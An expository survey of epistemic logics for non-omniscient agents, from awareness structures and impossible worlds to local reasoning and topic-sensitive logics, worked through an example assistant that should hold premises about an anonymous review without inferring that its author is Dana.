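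The definition of explicit belief fits the filter, because the awareness set picks out part of implicit belief, which is already closed under consequence. Nothing in an awareness structure corresponds to making an inference. An assistant that worked as a filter would derive f and then delete it, whereas a derivator would never have f. This difference matters because the conditions for selective non-inference have to hold throughout the assistant's reasoning.

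The two procedures sometimes lead to the same beliefs. If f is the only letter outside the vocabulary, replacing f with p throughout any derivation of an f-free conclusion from the seven f-free base sentences gives a correct derivation without f. The premises and conclusion stay the same, so the derivator can reach everything the filter keeps. The results differ when the vocabulary is p, r, u, v. The filter keeps v because v follows from the whole base, but the derivator can use only p, p→r and r→u, which do not imply v.

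Huang and Kwast reply that awareness is meant to describe the beliefs an agent actually has, which depend on psychological matters such as attention, prejudice and how important a subject seems. Such a description does not have to explain how the agent arrived at those beliefs. This defence is fair when an observer wants to record what an agent believes, but a designer building the agent needs to know which procedure will produce those beliefs.

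Another possible reply is to interpret awareness as covering whatever the agent can compute within time t. But that computation takes place outside the logic, and the awareness set only records the results. Konolige's own alternative, presented in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), gives the agent an initial set of beliefs and an explicit process for drawing some of their consequences.

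### Requiring the premises as well

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) changes the definition of explicit belief. Its example has two students who are asked "Is angle x 30 degrees?". Both implicitly know the three facts of elementary geometry used in the proof. The second student is unaware of one of them, that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it, and so cannot finish the proof. But the question mentions 30 degrees, so this student is aware of the answer. Since the answer also follows from what the student implicitly knows, Fagin and Halpern's definition counts it as explicit knowledge.

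Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat two worlds as looking the same to an agent if it is aware of the same letters at both and each of those letters has the same truth value at both. The agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and φ is true at every world it can reach through any chain of steps, where each step leads either to a world that looks the same or to one that the agent's information does not rule out. Explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both is no longer enough. If the agent is aware of every letter, the new definition agrees with the old one.

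The review example shows the difference. Consider all the worlds that obey the seven conditionals, and suppose the assistant's information separates two of them exactly when they differ on p or q. In other words, the assistant knows the rules and has seen where the review came from and what it cites. Let its vocabulary be p, r, u, v.

All eight letters are true at the actual world. The assistant cannot tell this world from a second one where p, r, u and v are true but q, s, t and f are false. At that second world, its information would not rule out a third where v is false as well. The assistant therefore does not explicitly know v, although it would under Fagin and Halpern's definition. It still explicitly knows p, r and u, because no link leads to a world where any of them is false.

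This result seems right, since the assistant has no access to half of the argument for v. But the new definition does not turn the logic into an account of deduction. Kubono and Tojo say they do not aim to cover the chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate. They model missing vocabulary, and they describe what the agent knows after its reasoning is complete.

### Knowing that one is unaware

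Economists developed models of unawareness, mainly for agents who have not thought of some possibility. Modica and Rustichini proposed that an agent is aware of φ if it knows φ or knows that it does not know φ. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper extended this work to several agents. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) describes both approaches as special cases of Fagin and Halpern's logic. Both assume that an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every propositional letter in it. They also assume that agents know what they are aware of, so the awareness set is the same at every world an agent considers possible.

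Economists had a reason to look for special models. In 1998, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that standard possible-worlds models leave no room for unawareness if three plausible conditions hold:

1. An agent that is unaware of φ does not know φ, and does not know that it does not know φ.
2. No agent ever knows that it is unaware of φ.
3. An agent that is unaware of φ is also unaware of being unaware of φ.

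Suppose an agent is unaware of φ, and let ψ be the sentence "the agent is unaware of φ". By the third condition, the agent is also unaware of ψ, so by the first, it does not know that it does not know ψ. But the second condition makes "the agent does not know ψ" true at every world, and in a standard model an agent knows whatever is true at every world. The agent therefore does know that it does not know ψ. This is a contradiction, so the agent cannot be unaware of anything.

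The argument does not apply to explicit belief in Fagin and Halpern's logic, because an agent that is unaware of a sentence does not explicitly believe it, even if it is a universal truth. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) deny that the theorem rules out standard models in general. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that such models may be inadequate for only one.

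When letters generate awareness, the assistant also cannot explicitly believe that it is unaware of f, because the sentence ¬Af contains f. It therefore cannot represent the restriction placed on it, and whoever maintains the restriction has to keep the word "Dana" somewhere else.

The assistant can still believe that there is *something* it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but cannot say what they are. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences, so X∃x¬Ax means the agent explicitly believes there is some sentence it is unaware of. The sentence ∃x¬Ax contains no letters, so an agent whose awareness depends only on letters is automatically aware of it. If the agent also knows what it is aware of, as economists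 usually assume, an assistant unaware of f will always believe that it is unaware of something.

Under the same assumptions, however, no agent can be unsure whether it is aware of everything. The 2009 paper solves this problem by letting different worlds have different vocabularies. The agent can then consider two worlds possible even though one has sentences it is unaware of and the other has none.

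Another disadvantage of the original logic with variables is that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula in it is valid. Ågotnes and Alechina replace the variables with two kinds of operator. One expresses that an agent is aware of everything, and the other that one agent is aware of everything another is aware of. These are enough for the doctor's case, and an algorithm can decide validity in the resulting logic using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

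### When awareness returns

So far the designer has chosen the awareness set directly. Lorini and Song instead compute it from the agent's base in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in its base and is aware of every letter that occurs in them. The assistant is aware of f because f occurs in two of its rules, and the designer can make it unaware of f only by deleting both. Adding even the tautology f∨¬f to the base would make it aware of f again.

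In this logic, an agent can be aware of f and implicitly believe it without explicitly believing it, because f is not in the base. But v is not in the base either, so the assistant does not explicitly believe v.

Kubono and Tojo describe a change of awareness with an operator that adds letters to an agent's awareness set and changes nothing else in the model. This exposes a serious weakness in using awareness to keep f underived. Suppose f is the only letter the assistant lacks, and a user asks, "Is the author Dana?" If the question puts f into the assistant's vocabulary, the assistant explicitly believes f at once, without any inference, because it already believed f implicitly. Kubono and Tojo's definition gives the same result.

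The smaller vocabulary p, r, u, v is more robust under their definition. Adding f alone does not give the assistant explicit knowledge of f, because it still has no access to the evidence that the review cites an unpublished dataset. It explicitly knows f only once q is restored too. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, the question alone would be enough, however small the vocabulary was.

Forgetting is harder to undo. If a user mentions Dana, the assistant regains the name but not the two deleted rules, so f still does not follow from its beliefs. If the user also mentions that Dana is the only person in Lisbon with access to the data, the assistant can again derive f in one step.

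## Impossible worlds, and how any set of beliefs can be described

In an awareness structure, f is true at every world the assistant considers possible, and only the awareness set keeps it from being an explicit belief. Another approach lets the assistant consider a world where f is not true even though sentences that imply f are. No possible world is like that, so this approach needs *impossible worlds*, scenarios in which some laws of logic fail.

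Hintikka's *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975) proposed impossible worlds as a way to model people who overlook consequences. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice does not know whether some large number n is prime. It seems natural to say that she considers two worlds possible, one where n is prime and one where it is not. If n is prime, it is prime at every possible world, so the second world has to be impossible.

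In 1982, Veikko Rantala removed all restrictions on impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that his semantics gives each compound sentence at an impossible world its own arbitrary truth value, as if it were a sentence letter. "φ and ψ" can therefore be true there while φ is false. An impossible world thus amounts to the set of sentences true at it.

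The definition of belief stays the same, except that W′, the set of worlds the agent considers possible, may now include impossible worlds. A formula is still valid if it is true at all *possible* worlds. The tautologies of ordinary logic, such as φ∨¬φ, therefore remain valid, but K(φ∨¬φ) is not valid.

### A second world for the review

Let w be the possible world where all eight letters of the review example are true. It is the only possible world that fits the base. Add an impossible world x, which contains every sentence true at w except f, and let the assistant consider both worlds possible. The assistant then believes everything that follows from the base except f. But it also believes ¬¬f and f∧p, just as it did when f was the only sentence missing from its awareness set.

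A more careful choice avoids this. Let y be the world that results from these instructions:

1. Count f as false and the other seven letters as true.
2. Treat the two rules about Dana, r∧s→f and t∧u→f, as if they were letters, and count both as true.
3. Work out every other sentence by the usual truth rules.

Suppose the assistant considers w and y possible. All nine base sentences are true at both worlds, so retention holds. A sentence without the letter f has the same truth value at both, so the assistant believes every f-free consequence of the base, and region reasoning holds for the large region. Omission holds because f is false at y. The sentences ¬¬f, f∧p and p→f are also false at y, so the designer doesn't have to list them as exceptions.

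This assistant can also think about f, unlike one that lacks the word "Dana". It believes f∨¬f and treats the question as open, though f is still only one inference away from its beliefs. It believes r∧s→f but not the equivalent sentence ¬(r∧s)∨f, because the latter is false at y. It can combine the two rules with other sentences, but its beliefs never reflect what the rules mean.

### Worlds that obey a weaker logic

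Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief uses more orderly impossible worlds. A sentence can be true, false, both or neither at one of these worlds, but "and" and "or" behave normally. "If φ then ψ" means ¬φ∨ψ, so modus ponens can fail. If p is both true and false at a world and r is only false, then p→r is true there because ¬p is true, but r is not true even though p is.

An agent's beliefs in this logic are closed under the rules that hold at all such worlds. For example, an agent that believes p∧q also believes p, q, and p∨φ for any φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even this weaker closure seems wrong for a finite agent.

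The logic is difficult to use for selective non-inference because it gives up modus ponens everywhere. Suppose the assistant considers every world of this kind where the base is true to be possible. One of these worlds makes p and q both true and false, and makes the other six letters only false. All nine base sentences are true there, so the assistant does not believe r, s, t, u, v or f. It loses the harmless conclusion v along with f because the arguments for both use the same rules.

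A designer could get v back by selecting the worlds individually. The assistant could consider only w and a second world where r and t are both true and false, f is only false, and the other letters are only true. The base is true at this second world too. Every f-free sentence that is true at w is also true there, because r and t keep the value "true" and only gain the value "false". The assistant therefore has all the f-free consequences and lacks f, but this comes from the choice of worlds and not from the weaker logic. It also has to take seriously that the author both works and does not work in Lisbon, which on Jago's view no rational agent could do.

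### Any set of beliefs whatever

The same state of belief recurs in different logics because several kinds of structure can represent any finite list of explicit beliefs. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that establishes this for awareness, impossible-worlds, syntactic and algorithmic knowledge structures.

*Let F be any finite set of sentences, and let D be any consistent set of sentences about the facts. For each of the four kinds, there is a structure with a possible world where every sentence in D is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F.*

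The proof is short. In every case, the structure has a single possible world, with truth values that make all of D true. The rest depends on the kind of structure:

- In a syntactic structure, F is the list of known sentences.
- In an awareness structure, F is the awareness set, and the agent considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true throughout W′, so awareness alone decides what the agent knows.
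- In an algorithmic knowledge structure, the agent's own procedure answers "Yes" to the members of F and to nothing else.
- In an impossible-worlds structure, the agent considers just one world possible, an impossible world at which exactly the sentences in F are true.

The theorem also holds for infinite sets, except that algorithmic knowledge requires a set whose membership an algorithm can decide. The set S of the base and all its f-free consequences meets this requirement. A sentence belongs to S if it is one of the nine base sentences, or if it lacks the letter f and is true when all its letters are true, and an algorithm can check both conditions. All four approaches can therefore describe an assistant whose beliefs are exactly S. They can also describe an assistant that believes only the base and v, and this second assistant meets all four conditions for selective non-inference if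 the region contains only v.

This result gives these logics little support, because the same proof also works for an assistant that believes f and not v, or one that believes p∧q but neither p nor q. Halpern and Pucella show that without further restrictions, no principle about knowledge is valid in any of the four. A formula is valid only if it would be a tautology with each Kφ replaced by a letter. The designer decides which sentences belong to F, and the logic returns the same F, so it doesn't help explain why f is missing or what would happen if the assistant went on thinking.

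### Where the impossible worlds come from

Halpern and Pucella recognise this problem. They write that anyone who uses one of these structures has to explain where its list, awareness function, algorithm or impossible worlds come from. They sketch an answer for impossible worlds. People rarely write out each world they consider possible. They describe the worlds by some condition instead, and a careless description can let in impossible ones.

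In their example, one rule permits female students to play sports, and another forbids female faculty members to do so. Someone who imagines the possible cases by applying each rule separately will include a case where a woman is both a student and a faculty member. That case is an impossible world, because in it she is both permitted and forbidden to play.

Their construction starts with a set of candidate worlds and a *test*, which removes those the agent can recognise as impossible. In the review example, let the candidates be the 256 ways of making the eight letters true or false, with the two rules about Dana set as true in each. Suppose the test checks each candidate against the other seven base sentences but never checks those two rules against the letters. Exactly two candidates pass, the worlds w and y. Every letter except f is true at both, and f is true only at w. If the test also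 checked the rules about Dana, only w would pass, and the assistant would believe f.

This is a better explanation than a bare list, because it describes a procedure that could produce the assistant's beliefs. But the test itself now has to be selective, checking r∧s→v while ignoring r∧s→f. Halpern and Pucella also expect the test to improve and rule out more worlds as the agent puts more effort into it. That is a sensible way to model someone still working on a problem, but it means that more thought would reveal the author to the assistant unless something prevented the test from improving.

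### Where the approaches differ

The proof for awareness structures relied on an agent that considers no worlds possible. If W′ must contain at least one world, an awareness structure can no longer describe every set of beliefs, because everything the agent explicitly believes must be true together at some possible world. The agent can't, for example, believe both p and ¬p. An impossible-worlds structure can still describe an agent that believes both, as long as the agent considers only impossible worlds possible. This difference does not affect the assistant, because all the sentences in S are true together at w.

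Adding probability makes a bigger difference. Halpern and Pucella assign probabilities to the worlds the agent considers possible, and define ℓ(φ), the probability of φ, as the sum of the probabilities of those worlds where φ is true. The agent must now consider at least one world possible, since the probabilities have to add up to 1.

In an awareness structure, all these worlds are possible worlds, so every law of probability holds. The awareness set restricts what the agent knows but has no effect on ℓ. Suppose ℓ(r∧s) = 1 and ℓ(r∧s→f) = 1. Then both sentences are true at every world with positive probability, and so is f, which means ℓ(f) = 1 even if f is not in the awareness set. The assistant has no explicit belief that the author is Dana, but it gives that sentence probability 1.

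Less certainty about the premises would not help much. If each has probability 0.9, both are true with probability at least 0.8, so f also has probability at least 0.8. This matters if ℓ is supposed to be the agent's own estimate, though not, as Halpern and Pucella point out, if ℓ measures objective probability. An assistant that acted on such estimates would behave as if it knew who the author was.

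Impossible worlds allow the probability of f to be lower. Suppose w and y each have probability ½. Every base sentence still has probability 1, but f is true only at w, so ℓ(f) = ½. Since ¬f is true at y, ℓ(¬f) is also ½. If x replaces y, then ℓ(f) = ½ and ℓ(¬f) = 0, because neither sentence is true at x, and the two no longer add up to 1. The sum can also be greater than 1, if some world makes both sentences true. The probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, but apart from any link with what the agent knows, the semantics requires only that the probability of each sentence lie between 0 and 1.

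### No complete world hides its contradiction

The world y contains r∧s, r∧s→f and ¬f, so anyone who compares these three sentences can see that it is impossible. Hintikka wanted subtler worlds, whose contradictions are hidden from a reasonable agent. A designer would want the same, because an assistant that could rule out y in one step would then believe f.

Bjerring proved that such a world cannot settle every question. His theorem uses three definitions. A world is *impossible* if its sentences cannot all be true together under the ordinary truth rules. It is *complete* if, for every sentence A, it contains A or ¬A. It is *blatantly impossible* if its sentences yield an explicit contradiction (a sentence and its negation) after at most one application of an inference rule.

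*No collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions: at least one world is impossible, every world is complete, and no world is blatantly impossible.*

The proof uses a language with only "not" and "if", since the other connectives can be defined from them. Besides modus ponens, it needs a rule that infers both A and ¬B from ¬(A→B), because A→B is false only when A is true and B is false.

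1. Start with a set Γ of sentences that obeys the truth rules. That is, (a) ¬A is in Γ exactly when A is not, and (b) A→B is in Γ exactly when A is not in Γ or B is. Such a set is consistent. To see this, make each letter true if it is in Γ and false otherwise. Then work up from shorter sentences to longer ones. If A and B are true exactly when they are in Γ, conditions (a) and (b) ensure that the same holds for ¬A and A→B. So all the sentences in Γ are true together.
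2. Now let z be any world that is complete and impossible. By the first step, z must break (a) or (b) somewhere.
3. Suppose z breaks (a). Then for some A it contains both A and ¬A or neither. Completeness rules out "neither", so z contains an explicit contradiction.
4. Suppose z breaks (b) by containing A→B and A but not B. By completeness, it contains ¬B. Modus ponens gives B, which contradicts ¬B.
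5. The only other way to break (b) is for z to lack A→B although it lacks A or contains B. By completeness, z contains ¬(A→B), and it also contains ¬A or B. The rule for negated conditionals gives both A and ¬B, and one of these contradicts what z contains.

In every case, z is blatantly impossible, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

The result holds even when the original contradiction takes hundreds of steps to find, because a complete world must also settle all the intermediate questions, and somewhere along the way two neighbouring answers must conflict. The number of steps needed to expose this conflict depends on the rules. Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, calculates that with a slower set of rules it may take up to ten steps. That number does not grow with the depth of the original inconsistency.

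Any complete world where the nine base sentences are true and f is false violates a rule of inference. If r is false, the world violates modus ponens, because p and p→r are true. If s is false, it violates modus ponens in the same way with q and q→s. If r and s are both true but r∧s is false, it violates the rule for "and". If r∧s is true, it violates modus ponens because r∧s→f is true and f is false.

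The designer can choose only where the violation occurs. An early violation has the advantage of breaking fewer inferences. Take a world where r, u and f are false, the other letters are true, and p→r counts as true by stipulation. This world breaks one inference, whereas y breaks two, one for each rule about Dana. If the assistant considers this world possible along with w, it still believes v but no longer believes r or u. It gains little from losing those beliefs, because r→f is true at both worlds, so the assistant believes r→f and can reach f in two steps, through r.

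### Worlds that leave f open

The theorem does not apply to *partial* worlds, which contain neither A nor ¬A for some sentence A. One such world contains exactly the sentences in S. Applying modus ponens once gives f, but no contradiction, because the world does not contain ¬f. The sentences in S are consistent, and the world is unusual only because it contains r∧s and r∧s→f but not f.

In his thesis, Bjerring calls worlds like this *defective* and argues that a theory of partial worlds must admit them to avoid logical omniscience. He considers this a serious drawback, because if a world can contain A∧B and leave A open, nothing guarantees that an agent who knows A∧B will know A, and the theory again fails to describe a competent reasoner. The designer of the assistant, however, wants this kind of gap at f. The semantics doesn't confine the gap to f, so the designer still has to put it there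 by hand.

An assistant that can reason about gaps could also close this one. It might notice that a world containing r∧s and r∧s→f ought to contain f, and so rule out the partial world. Then f would be true at every world it had left. Bjerring observes that, in general, logical omniscience returns if agents can eliminate defective worlds this way.

A partial world works much like unawareness. Halpern and Pucella suggest that an agent is unaware of φ when neither φ nor ¬φ is true at the worlds it considers possible. Those worlds are then all impossible, though they may still be logically orderly about everything the agent is aware of. They add that this may represent the agent's own view better than an awareness structure, which gives φ a truth value that the agent cannot consider. As with awareness, the assistant either loses the two rules about Dana or stays one step away from f.

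### Jago's reply: the gap is never definite

Jago also uses partial worlds but, unlike Bjerring, thinks they can give a satisfactory account of a competent reasoner. His models measure how hard it is to find the contradictions in an impossible world by its *rank*, the number of nodes in the smallest proof tree that shows the world to be impossible. A consistent world has infinite rank. Only worlds of high enough rank count as genuine possibilities for an agent, but the threshold is vague, like the height at which a person becomes tall.

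The threshold also determines which inferences are trivial. A conclusion is a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the threshold makes the premises true and the conclusion false, though such a world may make the premises true and leave the conclusion open. A threshold of three is enough to make modus ponens trivial, and also joining two sentences into a conjunction. Inferring ¬A from A→B and ¬B requires a threshold of five, and inferring ¬A∨¬B from ¬(A∧B) requires seven. f is a trivial consequence of S at a threshold of three, but f and v each need a threshold of nine to be trivial consequences of the base alone.

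Jago's main theorem is that if an agent definitely knows some premises, and a conclusion is a trivial consequence of them, then it is never definite that the agent doesn't know the conclusion. In his models, something is definite if it holds on every way of making precise which worlds the agent considers possible. For each sentence A, if none of the agent's worlds makes A false, one of these ways removes the impossible worlds that leave A open.

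Suppose the assistant considers two worlds possible, w and the partial world that contains exactly S. Both contain r∧s and r∧s→f, so the assistant definitely knows these two sentences. The partial world does not contain f, the sentence that the author is Dana, so the assistant does not know f if both worlds remain possible. But neither world makes f false, so one way of making the assistant's possibilities precise removes the partial world and leaves only w, where f is true, and the assistant then knows f. It is therefore indefinite whether the assistant knows f, and in Jago's models no designer can specify an assistant that definitely knows r∧s and r∧s→f and definitely does not know f.

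Jago rejects models that link knowledge to trivial inference by "writing in by hand" the desired principle. His own model may be open to a similar complaint, since its definition includes a suitable way of removing worlds for every sentence A. Someone who accepted only one precise list of the assistant's worlds would find a definite gap at f.

However, the theorem covers only trivial consequences, so it does not rule out an assistant that believes just the base and v and definitely lacks f, as long as the threshold is below nine. But at any such threshold, v is not a trivial consequence of the base either, so the model does not explain how this assistant came to believe v.

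## Full reasoning inside separate clusters or subject matters

In the models so far, the assistant lacks f because the designer removed a word or chose a suitable impossible world. An agent might also lack f because it never uses the necessary premises together. Fagin and Halpern modeled such an agent with their logic of local reasoning, which they introduced alongside their awareness logic in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. The logic uses only possible worlds, and the agent reasons perfectly within each part of its information.

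### Several sets of worlds

Hintikka's definition of belief uses a single set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, replace it with a collection of sets, T₁, T₂ and so on:

Kφ is true if and only if, for at least one T in the collection, φ is true at every world in T.

Here a *cluster* is one of these sets together with the sentences true throughout it. An agent with only one cluster is an ordinary Hintikka agent.

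Each cluster is closed under logical consequence, as an agent's beliefs are in Hintikka's system. The agent therefore believes every logical truth and every consequence of any single belief, because the cluster that supports φ also supports whatever φ implies.

Beliefs from different clusters need not combine. Suppose p is true throughout T₁ but not T₂, q is true throughout T₂ but not T₁, and there are no other clusters. The agent then believes p and believes q, but does not believe p∧q. For the same reason, modus ponens can fail across clusters.

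Fagin and colleagues prove that adding two principles about belief to ordinary propositional logic gives a complete system: if φ is valid, we can infer Kφ, and if φ→ψ is valid, we can infer Kφ→Kψ. Neither principle lets us combine two beliefs into one. An agent can therefore believe both p and ¬p without believing everything, which was impossible in Hintikka's system. The agent believes the conjunction p∧¬p only if one of its clusters contains no worlds, and a modeller can rule out empty clusters.

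Without joining, the logic is also easier to compute with. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete for any number of agents, so it is no harder than in propositional logic. For Hintikka's basic system, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

Unlike awareness or impossible worlds, local reasoning cannot describe every set of beliefs. For example, no agent in this logic believes r∧s→f without also believing the equivalent sentence ¬(r∧s)∨f. This restriction helps explain missing beliefs, because an agent lacks a belief only when no single cluster contains enough premises to imply it.

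### The review in two clusters

Suppose the designer divides the nine base sentences as follows:

| Cluster | Base sentences | Some further beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| First | p, p→r, r→u, r∧s→f, t∧u→f, r∧s→v | r, u, s→f, t→f, s→v |
| Second | q, q→s, s→t | s, t |

Of the 256 possible worlds, 16 fit the first cluster and 32 fit the second. One of the 16 makes only p, r and u true, and one of the 32 makes only q, s and t true. Since f is false at both worlds, neither cluster supports it. The assistant believes r, s, t, u and both rules about Dana, but not f.

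Retention and omission therefore hold. Region reasoning holds if every sentence in the region is built either from p, r and u alone or from q, s and t alone. It fails if the region includes v, because v is false at the same two worlds. Both v and f depend on a fact about where the author works and a fact about access to the data, so keeping those facts apart blocks both conclusions, along with r∧s, t∧u and even p∧q.

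Neither cluster alone entails f, so no amount of reasoning inside one cluster can derive it. But reasoning inside the first cluster has already combined r with r∧s→f to get s→f, "if the author had access to the data, the author is Dana", and the second cluster contains s. If we take all the assistant's beliefs together, f is now one application of modus ponens away, although it was four steps from the original base. Full reasoning inside each cluster has therefore completed most of the derivation that identifies Dana.

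### Pooling the clusters

Fagin and colleagues also define what an agent would know if it pooled its clusters. It would then consider possible only the worlds that belong to every cluster. In the review example, T₁ and T₂ share a single world, w, where all eight letters are true, so after pooling the assistant would know both f and v.

This also happens if the designer keeps the original clusters separate but adds a third that combines their contents. An assistant that opened the third cluster to work out which policy applies would also identify Dana, unless it left out the rules about her.

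Leaving them out suggests a better division, since clusters can overlap. The first cluster stays as it is, and the second contains all seven base sentences that do not contain the letter f. The second cluster then supports r∧s, t∧u, v and every other f-free consequence of the base. Its only worlds are w and a possible world that differs from w in making f false. Retention, omission and region reasoning for the large region all hold, and no impossible world is needed.

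Local reasoning can do no more than this here, and f would still follow in one step if r∧s, which is in the second cluster, were combined with r∧s→f, which is in the first. The designer also has to know in advance which sentences must be kept in separate clusters. The logic records which cluster each belief is in, but it has no rule for moving a sentence from one cluster to another, so it cannot describe whatever keeps r∧s out of the first.

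A related logic in *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) attaches beliefs to the reasons that support them. An agent that accepts a single reason supporting both φ and φ→ψ believes ψ, but it may not if the two sentences come from separate reasons. The paper interprets this as an agent that has not yet done enough inference, "even though she is very close". On that interpretation, the agent would come to believe ψ with further thought, whereas the assistant has to leave its chosen consequences underived even then.

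Fagin and colleagues call an agent *narrow-minded* if, in each cluster, it takes that cluster to be its only one. Such an agent always believes that its own beliefs are closed under modus ponens. Suppose the assistant, with its original two clusters, is narrow-minded. (Each cluster then needs its own copy of w.) Because s is not true throughout the first cluster, the assistant believes there that it does not believe s. That belief is false, since it believes s in the second cluster. Asking this assistant about its own beliefs would not reveal the separation.

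### Closure within a subject matter

An agent's knowledge can also be divided by subject matter. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, use an example from Stalnaker. William III of England may have known that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William could not have known this, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons.

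Hawke and colleagues therefore give every sentence φ two components, the set of worlds where it is true and a *topic*, τ(φ). Logical connectives add nothing to the topic, so τ(¬φ) = τ(φ), and the topic of φ∧ψ or φ∨ψ is the combination of τ(φ) and τ(ψ). Each cluster also has a topic. An agent knows φ in a cluster if φ is true in all the cluster's worlds and τ(φ) is part of the cluster's topic. As in local reasoning, the agent knows φ if it knows φ in at least one cluster.

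This gives a restricted closure principle:

*Suppose an agent knows φ₁, …, φₙ in one cluster, these sentences jointly imply ψ, and τ(ψ) is part of the combined topics of φ₁, …, φₙ. Then the agent knows ψ in that cluster.*

The premises are true throughout the cluster's worlds, so the conclusion ψ is too. The cluster's topic includes the topic of each premise, so it includes their combination and therefore τ(ψ). An agent that knows "φ and ψ" must know φ, but one that knows φ might not know "φ or ψ", because ψ may introduce a new topic.

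Modus ponens never introduces a new topic, because its conclusion is already part of the conditional. Whatever topics the designer assigns, an agent that knows r∧s and r∧s→f in one cluster also knows f there. The same is true of the whole derivation from the base, since every letter in it occurs in some premise. An assistant that holds all nine base sentences in one cluster therefore knows who wrote the review. Topics alone cannot make an agent leave chosen consequences underived.

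Berto and Hawke's *Knowability relative to information* (2021) models what an agent can know given its total information, without separate clusters. It too drops the inference from φ to "φ or ψ" and keeps modus ponens, so it gives the same result.

### What the sentences are about

The designer could still give up some of the base and use a topic to choose which parts to remove. On a natural account, r, s, t, u and f are all about the author, p and q are about the review, and v is about the policy that applies to it. Allowing the assistant to reason about the author then also allows f. Excluding the author removes f, but it also removes all seven conditionals, since each is partly about the author. If w is the cluster's only world, the assistant still knows p, q and v, so it knows which policy applies but none of the reasons why.

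A finer account could treat the author's workplace, access to the data and identity as separate topics. Excluding identity removes f and the two rules about Dana, just as leaving f out of the vocabulary did in awareness logic. Hawke and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles awareness that depends only on letters, but point out that their topics are not linguistic. "The author is Dana" and "Dana wrote the review" can therefore share a topic even if the formal language gives them different letters. This helps with synonyms but not with "the Lisbon employee with data access", which combines two permitted topics.

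Hawke and colleagues leave open what topics are. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes one logical definition, on which a formula's topic is the smallest vocabulary in which an equivalent formula can be written. The topic of r∧s→f is then r, s and f, because no equivalent formula omits any of them. This definition makes no difference to the review, but the result for William would differ because logically equivalent sentences always share a topic. Adding "either there are nuclear weapons or there are not" to something he knew would not change its topic.

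David Lewis instead identified a subject matter with a way of grouping worlds by their answer to some question. The questions "Does the author work in Lisbon?" and "Did the author have access to the data?" together divide the worlds into four groups. Suppose every world in the model obeys the definition f ↔ (r∧s). The question "Is the author Dana?" then separates one of these groups from the other three without splitting any group. So whether the author is Dana is already part of the combined topic of r and s. On Lewis's account, the description and the name carry the same information, so a designer who uses it cannot exclude f while keeping r and s together.

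Questions could also determine the clusters. On Seth Yalcin's account, as Hawke and colleagues describe it, an agent has a separate set of worlds for each question it is sensitive to. The assistant could believe r in answer to one question and s in answer to another, and hold the rules about Dana under a third. This gives a reason for the boundaries, but the assistant again fails to derive v unless some question brings r and s together. Hawke and colleagues object that the account also fails to guarantee a more basic inference, since an agent sensitive only to the question "Is φ∧ψ true?" could believe φ∧ψ without believing φ.

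### Merging and reporting knowledge

Hawke and colleagues do not assume that merging clusters always produces the joint conclusions, because new knowledge can undermine old. In their example, Mary has one cluster in which she knows that her tax return has no mistakes, because she has checked it carefully. In another cluster, she knows that her reliable accountant has reported a mistake. When she puts the two together, she reasonably stops believing that the return is correct, even though the accountant is wrong.

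Formally, when an agent updates a cluster whose worlds are P with information whose worlds are Q, the new set must contain every world in both P and Q and no world outside Q. This leaves room for the assistant to merge its original two clusters without reaching f, but only by giving up a premise:

1. Update T₁ with T₂. The result contains w and lies inside T₂.
2. If f is still unknown, the result also contains a world where f is false.
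3. That world makes q, q→s and s→t true, because it belongs to T₂.
4. If it also made all six sentences in the first cluster true, it would be w, where f is true. So it makes at least one of the six false.

The assistant has then lost that sentence from both clusters, so retention fails. Nothing in the review example justifies the loss, since no premise casts doubt on any other.

Hawke and colleagues also notice that people say "Jones knows φ and ψ" even when Jones has never put the two together. They sketch a revised definition on which an agent knows a conjunction if it knows each part in some cluster, even if the clusters differ. With the original two clusters, the assistant would then count as knowing r∧s as well as r∧s→f. It would still not know f, because the revision changes how we report its knowledge without letting it infer anything more.

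### When grasping a topic reveals the answer

Hawke and colleagues themselves raise a further problem for topic-sensitive logics. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is true. It is then true at every possible world. In these logics, anyone who knows that the conjecture is either true or false already grasps its topic, and so counts as knowing that it is true.

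Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, argue that the problem affects all current versions of the approach. Their example is the trefoil knot, which is necessarily *chiral* (no rotation or shift turns it into its mirror image). In these logics, an agent can know that a shape is a trefoil knot without knowing that it is chiral, because chirality may be a new topic. But an agent who knows only that the shape is "a trefoil knot or chiral" has weaker information and yet must know that it is chiral, because that information already includes the topic. Rossi and Rosenkranz object that grasping a topic should not replace the mathematics needed to prove that trefoil knots are chiral. Separate clusters do not help, because the problem arises within a single cluster.

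The review example has the same weakness. Suppose w is the only world in the assistant's cluster, and its topic covers everything except the author's identity. The assistant knows r∧s but not f. If it accepts "r∧s or f", which is weaker than what it already knew, the topic of f enters the cluster and the assistant knows f. The account of belief change in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision* is designed to have this sensitivity, so logically equivalent pieces of information can lead to different revisions. For example, the assistant may come to know f if it is told (r∧s)∧(f∨¬f), but not if it is told only r∧s.

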